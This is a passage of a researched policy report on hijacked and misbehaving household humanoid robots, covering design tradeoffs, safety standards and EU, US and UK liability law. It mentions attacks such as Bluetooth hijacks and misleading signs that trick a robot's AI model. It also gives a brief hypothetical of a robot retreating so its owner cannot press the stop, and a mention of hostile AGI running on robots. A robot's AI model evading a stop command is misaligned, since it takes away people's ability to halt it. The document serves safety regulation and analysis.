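A ban on wireless reception would have blocked both UniPwn and Laflamme's Bluetooth attack. It would also slow down urgent repairs, because the maker could no longer send one to every robot at once. Vermeer and colleagues' solution is to deliver repairs through a wired charging station. A robot that docks every night would get a repair within a day, but a worm spreading as fast as the first Mirai outbreak could double almost 19 times in that period. A worm that spreads by radio couldn't reach these robots, though, so a few of the most urgent repairs would become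 less urgent. The tradeoff would be worst for robots that rarely dock or that have swappable batteries.

The ban also conflicts with another of RAND's proposals. Vermeer and colleagues want robots to have no more computing power than they need, partly so that a hostile AGI can't run on them. But without a wireless link, Jonas's robot couldn't consult a language model on a distant server and would need enough computing power to run one itself. The exception for authorised sources could cover the maker's server, but that server would then be the weak point, as Unitree's was.

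A remote stop requires outside access to the robots, so somebody who stole the means to use it could halt every robot at once. In a hypothetical example, if 100,000 care robots are in use and one in 2,000 is supporting a person's weight at any moment, a false stop would put 50 people at risk of a fall. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a robot shutting down should give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to reaching a safe place to wait. For a care robot, avoiding harm to people would have to include finishing any lift in progress.

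Limiting the channel to a stop signal would also help. A thief could then cause falls and inconvenience but couldn't steer the robot into anyone. Vermeer and colleagues also want authorised people to be able to direct robots away from danger by radio. That is more useful in an emergency than a stop signal alone, but much more dangerous if a thief gains access. A maker could require two people to approve any command to a whole fleet, though this would slow the response when the robots really are out of control.

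Tight force limits make a care robot less useful and still leave it able to cause serious injuries. A robot has to push upwards with about 340 newtons to take half the weight of a 70-kilogram person, but it can hold a full 2-kilogram kettle between two fingers by squeezing with only about 20 newtons, assuming ordinary friction. With a limit of 100 newtons, the robot therefore couldn't help Jonas's grandmother out of the bath but could still scald her with water from the kettle. Limits that vary with the task are better, but they depend on an AI model to recognise the task, and that model is open to attack.

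### Technical standards in late 2026

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, got a new edition in 2025. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists cybersecurity among the additions, but only as far as it affects safety. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, notes new text on local and remote control and on a single point of control. A single point of control is meant to prevent anyone elsewhere from starting a robot while a technician is working beside it.

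The new edition requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to an engineer writing in the electronics magazine ELE Times. For the method, it refers to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which relies on IEC 62443. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 itself.

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. Operators who follow it divide a system into zones and control every connection between them. The standards define four security levels, ranging from protection against careless or accidental misuse to protection against well-funded specialists. In a G1, the Bluetooth program and the motors would belong in different zones, so a flaw in the Bluetooth program shouldn't give an attacker control of the motors.

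None of this applies to Jonas's kitchen, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the published scope of the first part of ISO 10218, excludes consumer products and service robots used where the public has access.

Existing standards fit humanoid robots badly, even in factories. IEEE (2025), the international engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. When ISO proposed a new standard, it noted that the rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, and that those for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance. Robots that balance were already at work by then.

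The result is ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that could become unstable without power. It was still at the committee stage in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a components company that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

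Household robots come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase by June 2026. A catalogue summary of the draft includes protection against unauthorised access. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the update sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a standard can require protection without specifying how much.

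BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is the British edition of another draft, on the safety of household robots, which appeared in January 2026.

China is moving faster, at least in issuing standards. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They are mostly about whether a robot can do its job, and they cover perception, planning, movement, handling objects and simulated tests. One target is to pick up rigid objects at least 90 per cent of the time. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), a trade news report, describes the standards as recommended, so makers don't have to follow them.

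The next set of standards may cover security. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry (MIIT) announced plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) and gave the public a week to comment. The standards will cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data and record-keeping, and will take 18 months to draft, according to *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The plans follow a draft programme for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, reported in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

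Standard-writers have less research to draw on for security than for collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### How many robots on sale meet the standards

Nobody appears to have published a count of the robots that meet safety or security standards. No humanoid meets a finished international safety standard written for humanoids, because no such standard exists yet. Some makers may voluntarily follow parts of older standards or of IEC 62443, but a buyer would have to trust the maker's claim or pay for a test.

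Surve and colleagues' scores for three humanoids are the closest thing to a measurement. Three robots are too few to represent the market, since China alone has developed more than 400 humanoid models, by the Chinese ministry's count. The scores also compare each robot with a list of defences from research papers, so a robot with a perfect score might still not meet ISO 10218 or IEC 62443.

Manufacturers are already making humanoids in large numbers, before the standards are due. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that an official expected over 100,000 for the year. Even if output stayed at 100,000 a year, Chinese factories would make about 250,000 humanoids between the start of 2026 and mid-2028, when ISO's factory standard and China's mandatory ones are due. Makers could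 add better pairing and message checks to many of those robots through software updates, but they would probably have to take a robot apart to fit a separate safety controller.

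## Legal measures and who answers for a hijacked robot

Legal conditions for sale are meant to keep unsafe robots off the market. Liability rules determine who compensates an injured person, and criminal law punishes the hijacker. If a stranger hijacked Jonas's robot and made it hit Marta, a market regulator would deal with the maker, a civil court would hear Marta's claim for money, and a prosecutor would handle the case against the stranger if the police could find him.

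The European Union has more detailed rules for a hijacked robot than the United States or the United Kingdom. They come from several laws, which start to apply on different dates between September 2026 and August 2028.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The official text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines with powered moving parts. Several of them concern hijacking:

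- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
- The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not.
- Where the risks call for it, the control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to create a hazard.

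After UniPwn and UniBLEed, a maker could hardly claim that an attack over Bluetooth was unforeseeable. A misleading sign is a harder case because it doesn't corrupt any software. But showing a robot the sign is still a malicious attempt to create a hazard, so the requirement for the control system probably covers it.

The regulation also covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Makers may find the task limit hard to apply to a general-purpose humanoid. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so a maker that froze its robot's AI model before delivery might argue that the robot's behaviour no longer evolves.

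Some of the requirements also apply to rebellion. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command, and emergency stops must be visible and quickly accessible. A robot that ignored the button would clearly break these rules. The case of the plate-counting robot that backs away from Jonas's hand is less clear, because he never gets to give the command. A regulator could still object that a switch on a retreating robot isn't quickly accessible.

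According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must check six categories of machinery before sale, including safety components that use machine learning. A learned system that detects Marta and stops the arm would need this check. A learned planner that only decides where the plates go probably wouldn't, even though it might send the arm into her shoulder.

The regulation might not cover Jonas's robot at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth is radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, and a humanoid that empties the dishwasher might be one too, but the regulation doesn't define the term.

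Even then, the robot would have to meet other EU rules. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to meet basic requirements on protecting networks and personal data. The General Product Safety Regulation also requires consumer products to be safe. But neither set of rules includes the Machinery Regulation's specific limits on where a learning machine may move.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

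The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, so it should apply to Jonas's robot even if it isn't a household appliance. Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must give it secure default settings and protect it against unauthorised access.

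The official text on EUR-Lex also regulates what happens after the sale. The maker must handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

These duties also cover parts from other suppliers. A maker that sold a robot in 2028 with a version of ROS 2 as outdated as the G1's would itself have to fix any new flaws in that software or replace it.

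Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this includes vulnerabilities in products already on the market. After learning of one, a maker has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy, and must also inform the affected users.

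But the shortest deadlines apply only to "actively exploited" flaws, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the owner's permission. Laflamme hacked robots to get them repaired, so his discovery alone wouldn't have started the 24-hour deadline. The 2024 attacks on Ecovacs owners would have, had the law applied then. Once the main requirements apply, makers must still handle researchers' reports and repair the flaws.

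The act lets most makers assess their own products. It places some products, including smart door locks and security cameras, in a category with stricter procedures, but doesn't list household robots. The European Commission can add products to that category if manipulating them directly could endanger many users' health or safety, and humanoid robots fit that description at least as well as smart door locks do.

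### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The act was going to apply these duties directly to many AI safety components in machinery.

EU lawmakers changed this with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and it entered into force on 27 July. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission must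 instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament had sought to exempt all regulated products, including toys and medical devices, because it thought a second set of rules would duplicate existing ones. Of these product groups, the final law moved only machinery.

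Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to explain why. The objection is fair on training data and quality management, which the Machinery Regulation barely covers. It is weaker on records, because from January 2027 the regulation requires software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year.

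A maker that wanted to follow the AI rules early would have little guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the planned standards, which covers quality management.

If Jonas's humanoid counts as a household appliance, it may not be high-risk under the AI Act either. A product is normally high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, and the 2026 changes exclude assessments unrelated to health or safety, such as those for radio interference. The act's rules for general-purpose AI would still apply to the company that trained the robot's language model.

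| Date | What starts to apply in the EU | Effect on robots |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report exploited flaws and severe incidents, including in robots already sold |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date | Easier claims for people whom a defective robot injures |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Protection against corruption, limits on self-evolving behaviour |
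| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses | Mostly robots with sensitive jobs, such as identifying people for the police |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, support and updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery | Requirements for AI whose failure could injure someone |

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

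Marta would turn to the Product Liability Directive to recover her medical bills, since none of these conditions for sale provides compensation. The directive, published as the Council of the EU's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Each EU country has to write it into national law.

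Liability under the directive is strict, so Marta doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. She has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that software now counts as a product, even when it is built into something else.

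A court deciding whether a robot is defective considers safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of anything the robot learns after sale. If a defect and an intruder together cause an injury, the intruder's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the company that imported the robot.

The directive also makes some facts easier to prove. If Marta presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Marta may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.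 The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Suppose Marta would receive €30,000 for her injury if she won in court, and the case would cost her €9,000 whether she won or lost. If she has a 50 per cent chance of proving the defect, and then a 50 per cent chance of proving that it caused the blow, her overall chance of winning is 25 per cent. The case is then worth €7,500 on average, which is less than it costs. If the court presumes the defect because the robot broke a safety rule that was a condition for sale, her chance rises to 50 per cent and the average value to €15,000. Conditions for sale can therefore help an injured person even when the regulator has taken no action.

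### Who would pay for Marta's injury

Suppose that Jonas buys a new humanoid in an EU country in January 2028, and that it breaks Marta's arm some months later.

| Cause | Who would probably pay | What Marta must prove | Likely point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a known flaw that the maker left open | The maker or importer | The flaw made the robot unsafe and led to the blow | Whether the intruder used that flaw |
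| An intruder uses a flaw nobody had reported | Usually the maker or importer | The same | Whether anyone could have discovered the flaw |
| An intruder uses a flaw after Jonas refused the update | The maker, Jonas or both | For the maker, a defect. For Jonas, usually carelessness | Whether offering the update was enough |
| A joint sensor breaks, with no intruder | The maker or importer | An obvious malfunction in normal use | Whether Jonas had damaged the sensor |
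| The maker trained the robot badly, with no intruder | The maker or importer | The robot was less safe than people may expect | Whether a robot that worked as designed was defective |

Marta's claim is strongest if the maker knew about the flaw and did nothing. Makers can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared only after sale, but not if it comes from a missing security update that they could have supplied. Marta would still have to show that the flaw led to the blow. If the intruder got in with a password that Jonas had written on the fridge, the Bluetooth flaw would not have caused the blow.

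If nobody had reported the flaw, the maker could argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover it. This defence depends on what could have been known, not on what the maker's engineers had noticed. It would probably fail for a shared encryption key, since engineers have known about that mistake for decades. It has a better chance with a new kind of attack on an AI model. EU countries can limit the defence.

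The refused update is the least settled case. According to the directive's preamble, a maker shouldn't be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. But if the flaw was already there when Jonas bought the robot, the robot was defective from the start. Marta could then argue that her claim shouldn't be reduced because somebody else, whether Jonas or the intruder, contributed to the harm. The maker would reply that a robot with prompt, automatic updates is as safe as people can expect. A court would probably ask how clearly the robot had warned Jonas and whether the update would have disabled something he needed.

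Marta could also sue Jonas under national law. In Germany she would usually have to show that he was careless, for instance by ignoring several warnings. In France a person is generally liable for harm done by a thing in their custody, even if they weren't at fault. But in 1941 France's highest civil court decided that the owner of a stolen car no longer had custody of it and so didn't have to pay for an accident the thief caused. By analogy, Jonas might not be liable for harm his robot did while a hijacker steered it, though he would be if it malfunctioned.

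If nobody hijacked the robot and the cause was a broken sensor, Marta has a fairly simple claim, because a robot arm that flies out while unloading plates has obviously malfunctioned. If the cause was bad training, her claim is harder, since every part worked as the maker intended. Still, people are entitled to expect that a kitchen robot won't break a guest's arm to save a second. The maker chose the training, so it can't avoid liability simply by pointing out that nobody programmed that particular movement.

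To claim against the maker, Marta has to show that the robot was unsafe, whether it rebelled or was hijacked. The distinction therefore matters less to her claim than it does to an engineer. She is worst off if a stranger hijacks a robot that had no relevant defect, because then only the stranger, and perhaps Jonas, would owe her anything.

A robot that reached the market before 9 December 2026 would come under the 1985 law. Marta could still claim without proving carelessness, but she could not rely on the new presumptions or the explicit rule about missing updates. This applies to many of the humanoids made in 2026.

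In September 2022, the Commission had proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people who sue over someone's careless use of AI by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a link between the carelessness and the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal matters little for claims against a robot's maker, but a resident hurt by a robot that a care home had set up badly would have to prove the home's carelessness under ordinary national law.

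### The same injury outside the EU

The United States has no general federal law on the cybersecurity of consumer robots. A 2020 federal law sets security rules for connected devices that federal agencies buy. California has required "reasonable security features" in connected devices since January 2020, but individuals can't sue under that law.

Marta would therefore rely on state product liability law. A robot is plainly a product, though states differ on whether software alone is one. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The maker could argue that the intruder's crime, not the flaw, was the legal cause of the injury. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and it would be much harder to make under the EU directive. In September 2025 two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring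 product liability claims over AI systems in federal court.

Claiming compensation for a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone is much harder. After Miller and Valasek hacked the Jeep, owners of similar vehicles sued Fiat Chrysler, claiming they had overpaid for insecure cars. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they hadn't supported the claimed loss with evidence. Marta's broken arm would be evidence of a loss, but 10,000 owners of a hackable robot might not be able to show that they had lost anything.

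American lawmakers have paid more attention to where machines come from. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 restricts federal purchases of Chinese drones, and a 2025 rule phases out Chinese software and hardware for connected cars. Members of Congress have called for similar limits on Chinese robots. A ban could reduce the risk that a foreign government would force a maker to send out a harmful update, but it wouldn't protect anyone from Bluetooth or cloud flaws in domestic products, such as the cloud flaw that exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuum cleaners from SharkNinja, which is based in Massachusetts.

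The United Kingdom has had security rules for consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. Makers may not use a universal default password, must explain how to report flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The password rule would have blocked Mirai's main way in, but it doesn't cover cryptographic keys, so it would not have prevented the use of shared keys behind UniPwn. The law also sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker could lawfully promise only one year.

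British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 rules, so Marta could claim without proving carelessness, but the new presumptions wouldn't apply. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, has begun reviewing whether these rules suit digital products.

China has no binding standards for humanoid robots yet, but rules from September 2021 require Chinese makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They must report a flaw even if no one has used it in an attack, unlike under the EU's 24-hour rule. The Chinese rules also restrict what researchers may publish about a flaw before a fix exists. Critics fear that state hackers could use the reports to exploit flaws before makers fix them.

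### Punishing the intruder

Hijacking a robot is already a crime in many places, because the robot contains a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits damaging a computer without authorisation. An offender who knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury this way can get up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, an unauthorised act that causes or risks serious harm to human welfare can lead to a life sentence in the gravest cases. Someone who steers a robot into a person has probably committed an assault as well, just as if he had used a remote-controlled car.

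The computer-crime rules fit less well when the attacker uses words. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish serious cases of illegal access to a computer system, but only where the offender gets past a security measure. A person who holds up a sign in front of Jonas's robot hasn't bypassed a password or a lock. Prosecutors might instead charge the person with interfering with a computer system, or with assault if someone gets hurt. A prank that only makes the robot drop a plate could fall outside all of these offences.

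Criminal law depends on finding the offender. Someone who hijacks a robot over Bluetooth has to be within range, but someone who gets in through the manufacturer's cloud may be in a distant country that won't extradite him. Even a convicted hijacker may have no money to compensate the victim. Manufacturers, importers and insurers are easier to find, which is a practical reason to let victims claim from them first.

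### Whether the robot itself should be liable

In a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

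Supporters of the idea point out that a legal person doesn't need a mind, since a company can own property and pay damages. If a robot had its own fund, Marta could claim from that fund without working out which of several companies had supplied the faulty part. Under a similar arrangement in Roman law, a master let a slave trade with a limited sum called the *peculium*. The legal scholar Pagallo has discussed a digital version.

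In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields signed an open letter against electronic personality. One signatory, Nathalie Nevejans, the law lecturer who had spoken at the French hearing, warned that electronic personality would erase manufacturers' responsibility. A robot could pay compensation only from money somebody had given it. If its fund held €100,000 and it caused €1 million of harm, the victim would lose €900,000 unless the maker remained liable too. Without that liability, the maker would also have less reason to prevent serious injuries, since the fund would limit its costs.

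The objection is convincing, because compulsory insurance offers the main benefit without shielding the companies at fault. Marta would still have one obvious place to send her claim, and the insurer could recover the money from whichever company was at fault. Electronic personality makes even less sense for a hijacked robot, since the robot would owe damages for an act that a hijacker chose and a maker failed to prevent. The Commission didn't take up the proposal, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems should have no legal personality.

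### Is the law unprepared?

EU law is at least partly prepared for AI robots that people can trick into dangerous behaviour, although Barez wrote in June 2026 that current laws in the UK, the US and the EU appear "completely unprepared" for them. He recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, already requires an emergency stop on most machines and requires self-evolving machines to stay within a defined movement space. Barez also asks whether the user, the robot's maker or the AI developer should take the blame. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim from the robot's maker and from the developer of a defective AI model that the maker built into it.

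Barez has a stronger case about how the law works in practice. He notes that nobody has tested these liability laws in such situations, and a judge may read "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" narrowly or broadly. A humanoid sold in the summer of 2026 also reached its owner before much of the EU's protection applied, including the new liability rules, the Machinery Regulation and most of the Cyber Resilience Act. His criticism applies even more to the United States and the United Kingdom, because neither has a general rule that a household robot must withstand a foreseeable attack.

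The most important gap in EU law for Jonas's kitchen is that the rules for learning machines exclude household appliances. They would protect a warehouse worker beside a humanoid, but might not protect Marta beside the same model at home. The Commission could state in guidance that a general-purpose humanoid isn't a household appliance, and lawmakers could remove any doubt by amending the regulation.
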